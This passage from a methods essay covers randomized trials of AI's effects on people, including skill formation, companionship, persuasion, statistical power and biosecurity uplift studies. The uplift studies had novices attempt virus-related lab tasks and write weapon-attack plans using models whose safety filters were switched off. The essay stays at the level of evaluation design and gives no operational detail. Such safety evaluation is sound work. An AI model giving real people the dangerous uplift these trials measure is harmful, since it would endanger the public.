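Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken soon afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The reported d of 0.74 implies an interval for the loss of about 4 to 30 percentage points, so the true loss could be minor or severe. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. People who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than people who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so this is also only a correlation.

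Effects on performance can be much larger while people are using the AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomized 68 students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Students with the model gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it (odds ratio 7.0, 3.8 to 14.4). In one case, 85% of the students with the model were right, compared with none of the others. This comes close to a large-effect design and is good evidence of what students can do with a model, but it does not measure what they would remember without one.

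Ordinary coursework cannot establish how AI affects learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

### Months and years

The longest randomized exposure to AI in these trials was four weeks, and trends within a month are a poor guide to later effects. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all groups. At that rate, it would rise by the full length of the scale within a year, which is impossible for anyone who starts above zero. Much of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the AI, so the rise may not have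 been a steady trend. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether the effects of flattery would grow or level off.

Some important changes also take longer than a month. A friendship can survive three weeks of neglect but not three years, and a doctor is unlikely to lose a diagnostic skill within a few days of relying on AI. People may also adapt in helpful ways, such as by learning which of an AI's answers to check. The learning trials tested people soon after they first used the AI for the material, so they could not measure the gradual loss of an established skill or this kind of adaptation.

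Longer studies give up random assignment and lose many of their participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 responded, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Its statistical correction for dropout depends on assumptions about why people left. The remaining users would look worse off than the original group if people whose lives had improved were less likely to answer, and the study would understate the problem if the most distressed users dropped out. Without random assignment, even a complete follow-up would not show whether the chatbot made people unhappy or whether people who were already unhappy were more likely to keep using it.

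A more informative design would pay a randomly chosen group of existing users to stop for several months and follow everyone, including those who go back early. Researchers could then study people who had already formed a habit, without asking anyone to increase their use. But the trial would measure the effect of stopping, which can differ from the effect of starting, because someone who gives up an AI companion does not return to the life they would have had without it.

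## The effect to expect when AI helps people with difficult or dangerous tasks

AI has a large effect on a difficult task when people can hand in what it produces, and a smaller or less certain effect when they have to carry out its advice themselves. Novices with AI answered about 17% of written biology problems correctly, compared with 5% for novices who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with models of the same generation, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

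Most of this research is about the fear that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, so participants work on harmless tasks or write answers and plans that nobody carries out.

### The first studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an early RAND study, published in 2024, that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). However, a trial with 15 teams in two roughly equal groups has 80% power only to detect effects of about d = 1.6 or larger, which is larger than any effect in the persuasion trials. In an OpenAI study of 100 participants published the same year, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by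 less than 1 point on a 10-point scale, which was also not a significant difference.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested physical work instead. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology lab, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The difference is 40 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.52.

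Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should record in detail where people succeed and fail rather than seek statistical power, because people and circumstances vary too much. Their own observations were useful. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them. Watching five people use an AI can show how it helps or misleads them, but not how often people succeed with it when they would otherwise have failed.

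### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of physical work in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

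Participants worked alone in 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. Together the tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one. Scientists who did not know which participants had AI assessed the samples. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

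| Task | Internet only (%) | Internet and AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78 | 82 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55 | 69 |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12 | 18 |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7 | 10 |
| All three core tasks | 7 | 5 |

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, because someone who fails at one of them cannot make a virus. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three (6.6%), and four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI could therefore have done anything from cutting people's chances of finishing by about three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had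 the higher success rate.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from growing cells, where the success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. The p-value was 0.059 in a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit, and would be about 0.1 in the usual two-sided test. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the one-sided p-value fell to 0.025. This comparison is less trustworthy because people decided whether to keep attending after they knew whether they had AI. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

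Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. The model uses the results of each task to improve the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

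These estimates suggest a modest benefit but are also compatible with none. Even if AI raised the 6.6% success rate by a factor of 2.62, the upper limit, about 83% of novices would still fail. But for a task as dangerous as making a harmful virus, that increase in the number of people who could do it would be alarming.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses would be, because the steps within a task depend on each other. Anyone who reaches the end of a task has passed all its earlier steps, so a few unusually capable people could put their group ahead at every step. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

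Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Planning for 40% and getting 5%

The trial was large enough to detect the effect its planners expected. They assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. A trial with 75 people per group has a 90% chance of detecting that difference in a one-sided test.

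The low success rates left the trial with less power than planned. In a group of 76, doubling a success rate of 18.8% adds 14 successes, but doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only five. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the 6.6% success rate they observed without AI, they had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17%). A trial would need about 640 people to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the rate itself, from 6.6% to 13.2%, in a two-sided test.

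In any long project, AI can help people a lot and still have an effect that is hard to detect, because few people finish. Suppose that a project has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting each one right. Only 2.8% of novices will finish. If AI raises the chance at each step to 75%, then 5.6% will finish. AI has doubled the success rate, but a trial would need about 1,600 participants for 80% power to detect the difference.

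Outside experts were also too optimistic. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

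The planners also underestimated how many novices could grow cells. They had expected novices to struggle because people usually learn this from a mentor, but more than half of those without AI managed it. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilot studies may be necessary to estimate success rates realistically. A pilot of 15 people would be too small. If one of them finished, the confidence interval for the success rate would run from almost 0% to 32%, which includes both the 18.8% the planners assumed and the 6.6% they observed.

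After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If 6.6% still finished without AI in 2030, a trial would need about 1,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the predicted improvement.

### Wrong advice as well as unpracticed hands

Some people took the result as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. On this view, a better chatbot would not help novices much, because they lack practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give good reason to doubt that this was the whole explanation. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI.

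The study looked closely at DNA assembly. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to combine and which method to use. Someone can do this part entirely on a computer, so a language model might be expected to help most with it.

In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials. The notebooks showed that 27 of them used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people with a chance of succeeding at the task, and 12 of them (41%) did. The original analysis implies a success rate of only 21% for the work by hand, which makes that work look like the main obstacle. The rate is lower because the analysis recorded 56 people as having requested the right materials, when many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

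The conversations showed that the models had frequently given wrong advice. A novice who follows such advice will fail however steady their hands are.

The recoding changes the explanation for the failures but not the trial's result, since the same number of people completed the task. The 41% may also overestimate how well the others would have done by hand, because people who found the right combination may have been more careful or capable than those who did not. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the rest would have failed later anyway.

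Even so, the reanalysis gives reason to expect newer models to help more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts. On an optimistic estimate, if all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%.

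Another trial of the same size could still miss this improvement. With a two-sided test, it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference between 32% with AI and 18% without. If the share of people completing the whole core sequence with AI also doubled, from 5.2% to 10.4%, the chance of detecting the difference from the 6.6% without AI would be about 13%. So the 2025 result is weak evidence about today's models, and a second nonsignificant result would not rule out that they are better.

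One such trial, described by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and occupied a team of four for over a year. People who could run it were harder to find than the money. Four leading models came out during the trial, and companies typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on every model predict what people can do with it. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after releasing a model, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. Testing several models in one trial also makes each comparison less precise, because it divides the same participants among more groups.

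Trials of this size would be big enough to detect a large effect. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a finding that would matter for policy. With a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a trial needs only about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift that large.

### Written questions and written plans

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models, mostly from the first half of 2025. On one set of virology questions, novices with AI scored 28%, novices with only the internet scored 5%, and experts without AI scored 22%. The comparison with the experts is not quite fair, since they had at most 30 minutes per question.

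The best-known figure from this study, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio misstated as a multiple of accuracy. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the error. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, or about three and a half times. The odds rose about fourfold, from one right answer for every 19 wrong ones to about one for every five. The difference matters when comparing the figure with Active Site's 0.79, which is a ratio of success rates.

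The design has weaknesses too. Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between having AI and not having it in a fixed rather than random order. The other 47 participants typically completed one long task each, with random assignment. Answering many questions both with and without AI makes the estimate for those ten people more precise, but it does not make them representative of novices in general.

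These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the AI could supply the answers. On several question sets, models working alone scored higher than people using them, so a novice could do very well by copying the model's answers without understanding them.

In the laboratory, the AI could supply only instructions, and the participants had to do the work. The comparison group also had good instructions, including videos of people doing similar work. Mistakes also did more damage than on a written test, because a wrong choice at the start of a laboratory task can waste weeks of otherwise competent work, while a wrong written answer loses only the marks for that question.

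AI does not always have a large effect on written tasks, though. In one of Zhang and colleagues' long tasks, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone received the research paper that the task was based on, so people without AI already had much of what it would otherwise have helped them find. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so this result is less reliable than the others.

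Gupta and colleagues at Amazon, working with outside specialists, also found mixed effects on written work. They asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some participants used AI from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI, then used it to revise the plan. Experts rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which ones involved AI.

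The researchers decided in advance that a material improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple outcomes and at least 10% of the rating scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The unreleased model they tested met this standard only for radiological weapons. After changes to the model and its filters, the researchers no longer found a material improvement in a further test. They found none in biology, but they had only about 45 people in each group for each type of weapon, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

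The size of an effect probably depends on how much of the scored result the AI can supply and how easily people could get the same thing elsewhere. AI can supply the whole answer to an obscure virology question, which a search engine often cannot. It can also supply instructions for growing cells, but people can find those on YouTube. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA, the AI could in principle have supplied the answer, but the models of 2025 often got it wrong. This explanation fits the results, though no trial has tested it by varying these conditions one at a time.

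### Experts and newer models

Researchers have more recently tested whether AI also helps people who already have training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a trial in which seven PhD chemists did a written exercise with the model and three did it with only the internet. Anthropic reports a significant benefit from the model. If "significant" has its statistical meaning here, the two groups' scores can hardly have overlapped. There are 21 possible pairs of one chemist who had the model and one who did not, and an ordinary rank-based test gives p below 0.05 only if the chemist without the model scored higher in at most one of them.

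In another exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but if all six teams had been equally good, teams without a specialist would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

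Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a similar exercise with five teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Both results could mean that AI greatly reduces the value of specialist knowledge, but with only five or six teams, many other explanations are possible.

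Neither exercise included a team without AI, so the estimates of how much AI helped are opinions, not measured treatment effects. In June, graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and in September seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Such opinions can differ greatly, even among experts. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third scored it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches.

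Experts may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and catch more mistakes. Anthropic's testers reported that users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to notice its errors. The Active Site trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells, but almost all participants were beginners, so it could not test this properly.

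A 2025 trial by METR shows how wrong people can be about the time AI saves them. Sixteen experienced software developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took about 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. If developers can misjudge their own recent work by that much, a grader's estimate of how long a project would have taken someone else deserves even less confidence.

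The 19% applies to those developers and the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools, in which AI appeared to save time. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. If AI would have saved the most time on those tasks, the follow-up underestimated its benefit.

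## Choosing the comparison, the outcome and the number of participants

Researchers planning a trial have to decide what the comparison group will do and what to measure before they can work out how many people to recruit. Both choices change the size of the effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

### The comparison

The same AI has a different treatment effect for each comparison group:

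| Comparison group | What the effect measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The AI plus everything that comes with taking part, such as attention and time spent on the subject |
| Neutral chat with an AI | The content of the conversation |
| Written message | What a conversation adds to the same case in writing |
| Human partner | How much better or worse the AI does than a person |
| Internet | What the AI adds to the tools people already have |

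A regulator who wants to know whether persuasive chatbots change opinions at all needs to compare them with a neutral chat, while a campaign considering replacing its leaflets with a chatbot needs to compare the chatbot with a written message. In the British policy experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points against the neutral chat and about 3 against the written message, so the campaign would need a much larger trial.

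In a trial of whether chatting with an AI affects loneliness, a neutral chat would expose the comparison group to the suspected cause, so some of the trials described earlier had that group keep a journal or play a word game instead.

Two comparison groups can separate two explanations for an effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether an AI persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued against the belief for three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that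 party. One comparison group saw a blank screen, and another read a general caution that AI systems can be biased.

After the conversation, people who had read the strongest warning, which accused the AI of partisan bias, agreed with the mistaken belief 0.22 SD more than the blank-screen group and 0.21 SD more than the group that read a general caution about AI's faults. The general caution made almost no difference, so the accusation of bias made the AI less persuasive. With only the blank screen for comparison, DiGiuseppe and Robison could not have told whether the accusation or the reminder of AI's faults had this effect.

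The experiment's main result was that the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, but it had no comparison group that chatted about something else. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest one. Random assignment supports attributing the difference of 0.34 points to the warning. The 28% is that difference divided by 1.20, and part of the 1.20-point fall may have happened without the AI, because people recruited for holding a belief tend to agree with it less when asked again. If agreement would have fallen by 0.3 points anyway, the AI's own effect was 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 points with the strongest one, a reduction of 38%.

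### The outcome

A graded scale usually carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome. In the drinks-tax example, a trial that compares average ratings needs about 780 people for 80% power to detect the 5-point effect. It needs about 1,230 if the researchers record only whether each person's rating is above 50, and about 2,900 if they record only whether it is above 90, which is rare in both groups.

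These figures assume that ratings follow a bell curve and all shift by the same amount, which is not always true of real effects. In the perceived-bias experiment, 34.4% of the blank-screen group completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. With about 536 people in each group, that difference is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, while the difference in average agreement is about 4.0. This is probably because anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0, so many people jumped to the end of the scale instead of moving part of the way. A planner who expects such jumps can reasonably use the number of people who make them as the outcome, but should choose the cut-off before seeing the data.

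Averaging the answers to several questions also reduces noise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, measured opinion with three questions about each policy. After the conversations, the SD was 29.2 points for the support question alone and 27.1 for the average of all three. If the effect is the same on each question, a trial using the average needs about 14% fewer participants.

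Long tasks allow a larger reduction in the number of participants. In the ten-step laboratory project imagined earlier, AI raised the chance of success at each step from 70% to 75%, and a trial that counted only finished projects needed about 1,600 people. Suppose the researchers give everyone a working sample at the start of each step, so people who fail one step can still try the next, and count successful steps instead. The average is then 7.0 steps without AI and 7.5 with it, and about 250 people are enough. A real trial would need more people, because some people are better than others at every step, which widens the spread of scores.

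But making a virus requires completing every step. AI could help with the easy steps but not the hardest one, which would raise the average number of steps completed but hardly change the number of finished projects. Measuring opinions instead of actions has the same weakness, as the petition experiments showed. A planner who cares about signatures has to count them, even if that takes a larger trial, and can also record opinions to help explain the result.

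### Eager participants, dropout and a plan in advance

Participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment offers some evidence on how serious this is. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, one saw a prominent label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and one saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion. The last group moved about half as far as the others, although participants who were trying to please should have moved furthest there, where the desired answer was most obvious. Demand effects could still run in the opposite direction, since some people may have resisted to show that they were independent. Outcomes that cost participants money, such as a donation from their own bonus, are harder to fake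 in either direction.

If the treatment affects who drops out, the randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable. In the same experiment, 6.3% of the people in the unlabeled group who reached the page about their policy did not finish, compared with 8.2% and 8.1% in the other two groups. Even if the roughly two extra people per hundred who left would have given ratings 50 points away from everyone else's, the group's average would have moved by only about 1 point. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also removed inattentive people before assigning groups, so the treatment could not influence who was removed. A planner who needs 392 people per arm and expects 10% to leave needs to recruit about 436 per arm.

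Some participants now use AI to take part. Detection software flagged 92 of the 1,500 people as having used AI to write some or all of their text. Excluding them changed the estimated effect of revealing the instructions only slightly, from 6.8 points to 7.2.

Preregistration means publishing the main outcome, the exclusions and the analysis before collecting data. It guards against picking the best-looking result afterwards. If an AI has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Researchers can still depart from the plan, but readers can see that they did. For example, DiGiuseppe and Robison planned to adjust for extra variables chosen by an algorithm, but explained that they didn't because it barely improved precision.

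### How many people

With n people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two arms' averages is √(2/n) SDs. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials will land above that line and half below it, so power is 50%. To get 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 SDs below its center. The effect therefore has to satisfy

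$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{2/n}$$

and solving for n gives the number of people in each arm:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| d | Effect in points if the SD is 25 | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,570 | 3,140 |

The formula is only approximate for very small samples, because the SD can't be estimated well from four people per arm. The usual test allows for this, so with four per arm it has only about 65% power to detect a d of 2, and it needs six per arm to exceed 80%.

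Vaccaro and colleagues want trials of dangerous capabilities to have 95% power, which means replacing 0.84 with 1.64 in the formula. Detecting a d of 0.2 then takes about 650 people per arm. The choice of comparison group affects the number even more. Detecting the 9.4-point effect of a persuasive chat takes about 110 people per arm, but detecting a 3-point advantage over a written message takes about 1,090.

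For a yes-or-no outcome with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

A trial needs about 430 people per arm to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate, and about 2,300 per arm to distinguish 1% from 2%. Its planners have to guess both the rate without AI and the size of the effect, and a wrong guess can ruin the trial. This happened to Active Site, whose planners expected almost three times as many novices to finish as actually did.

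The hardest number to choose is d, the assumed effect size. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, criticize the two usual ways of choosing it. The first is to use an estimate from a pilot or a single earlier study, but these estimates are noisy, and the ones that attract attention tend to be too high. The second is to use the smallest effect that would matter, but this can be larger than the effect that is likely to exist, which leaves the trial too small to detect the real one. They recommend basing the assumption on outside evidence about plausible effects.

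Their second objection is weaker when the trial has to inform a decision. If a 2-point shift would not change the decision, researchers do not need the power to detect it. They can recruit enough participants to detect the smallest effect that would change the decision, and use earlier trials to judge how likely they are to find an effect that large.

### Asking people beforehand

Much of the spread in people's final answers comes from differences that existed before the trial. If researchers measure those differences first, they can remove the predictable part and compare what is left. When a baseline measure explains a share R² of the variance in the outcome, the number of people needed falls to

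$$n \times (1 - R^2)$$

Adjusting for a baseline measurement that explains 45% of the variance in the outcome reduces the number of people needed per arm from 392 to about 216. In the American election trial, earlier preferences explained almost all of the variance in later ones, so the same calculation for a d of 0.2 gives about 24 people per arm.

Subtracting each person's first rating from the second is less efficient than adjusting for the first rating. Subtraction multiplies the required number of participants by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two ratings. A first rating that explains 45% of the variance in the second has a correlation of about 0.67 with it, so subtraction reduces the required number from 392 to about 258. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtraction makes the trial less precise than ignoring the first rating would. Adjustment almost never reduces precision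 in a large trial.

The baseline has to come before the treatment, unlike the chatting time that researchers adjusted for in the ChatGPT loneliness trial.

### Differences between effects

In statistics, an interaction is a difference between two effects, such as an AI's effect on younger people and its effect on older people. Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains where the factor of 16 mentioned earlier comes from.

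Suppose that N people take part, half of them young and half old, and that half of each age group talks to the AI. The main effect compares two groups of N/2 people, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where σ is the SD. The interaction is the effect among the young minus the effect among the old. It involves four groups of N/4 people, and each contributes its own noise:

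$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large, and the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people.

Gelman's multiple of 16 depends on how large the interaction is assumed to be relative to the main effect. If the effect is 25 in one group and 15 in the other, the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10, and estimating the interaction takes 16 times as many people as estimating the main effect. With effects of 30 and 10 it takes four times as many, and with effects of 40 and 0 it takes the same number. Something like the first case is a sensible guess for most differences between types of people.

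A trial with 80% power for its main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. In the perceived-bias experiment, a difference between the warning's effects on Democrats and Republicans would have been significant only if it was at least roughly 0.22 SD, which is as large as the warning's average effect.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) gives an example of the wider intervals. In the study, 1,800 people in Britain and 1,800 in the US judged a campaign contact described to them, which came from either a human or an AI and aimed either to inform or to persuade. In Britain, persuasive intent raised people's inclination to avoid future contact by 0.56 points on a 7-point scale (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.70). The interaction between persuasive intent and AI was −0.35, and its interval (−0.64 to −0.06) was about twice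 as wide.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that people would object to persuasion more when it came from an AI. In Britain, they found significant interactions in the opposite direction on four of six outcomes. None were significant in the United States, but the American estimates were all in the same direction as the British ones. The largest gap between the countries was 0.31 points, with a p-value of about 0.12, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that the two countries differed considerably.

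Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes it as a very common mistake to infer that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. The correct test compares the two effects directly. In one of the blog's examples, a study of 100 people found an effect, and researchers want to show that a new condition weakens it. If the condition removes 70% of the effect, the follow-up needs 800 people.

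### Two plans and their results

The plans for the disclosure and perceived-bias experiments show how these calculations work in practice, and what happens when an assumption turns out to be wrong:

| | Disclosure | Perceived bias |
|---|---|---|
| Effect the plan assumed (d) | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Variance the plan expected to explain | 45% | 50% |
| Variance the final model explained | about 49% | 16% |
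| Planned power | 97.8% | 90% |
| People per arm in the final sample | about 500 | about 536 |
| Main effect found (d) | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr planned to make more than one comparison, so they used a stricter significance level of 2.5%. Even at that level, about 260 people per arm would have given 80% power to detect a d of 0.20. They recruited nearly twice as many, which also gave them an 89% chance of showing that the AI label made little difference if it really made none.

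Final opinions were 6.8 points lower among people who saw the chatbot's instructions than among people who saw only the AI label, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The label alone changed persuasion by 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The label gave people little new information, since 98% of the unlabeled group also realized they were talking to an AI.

This result hardly conflicts with the conspiracy experiment, where announcing the AI's aim made no detectable difference, because that comparison had 80% power only for differences of about this size or larger.

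The 6.8-point effect is an average over everyone who was shown the instructions, but only 79% of them correctly recalled the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the effect was 8.6 points among people who remembered the disclosure because they had been shown it. This assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who forgot it, which is doubtful, because a warning can make people wary even if they don't remember it later. Inattention dilutes an effect, as does AI use by people in the comparison group.

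Rauchfleisch and Jungherr picked 60 policies on which AI had been especially persuasive in the earlier British experiments. This made it easier to see whether disclosure reduced persuasion, but opinions in the unlabeled group moved by an average of 12.6 points, which would probably be smaller for a random set of policies. That average is also the change from before the conversation to after it, since everyone in the experiment talked to the persuader and there was no group without a conversation to compare them with.

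DiGiuseppe and Robison chose a d of 0.15 as their smallest effect of interest because, judging by their pilot, it corresponded to a 25% reduction in persuasion. They say they have "no scientific justification for this number", although they considered it reasonable. Stating the number is still better than leaving it out, because readers can then disagree with it.

The final model explained 16% of the variance instead of the 50% they had assumed, probably because only people who agreed at least moderately with a belief could take part, so their starting positions varied too little to predict much. With the standard error they obtained, the experiment had about a 76% chance of detecting a true d of 0.15, instead of 90%. Reaching 90% would have taken about 790 people per arm. The experiment still detected an effect because the effect was larger than the one they had planned for.

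### What a small trial does to the estimate

A trial that is too small often misses a real effect and exaggerates the effects it does find. Suppose an AI has a true effect of 0.1 SD and each arm has 50 people. The standard error is √(2/50) = 0.2 SD, so an estimate has to reach 0.39 SD to be significant. Any significant estimate will therefore be at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect, and on average almost five times.

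Some significant results will also be in the wrong direction. If researchers ran this trial 1,000 times, about 79 of the trials would give a significant result. About seven of those 79, or one in eleven, would appear to show the AI having the opposite of its real effect.

Gelman and Carlin call these type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs when it is below about 10%. At 80% power, significant estimates are only 12% too large on average and practically never have the wrong sign. The original drinks-tax trial had 400 people and 52% power. If the true effect is 5 points, its significant estimates will average about 7.

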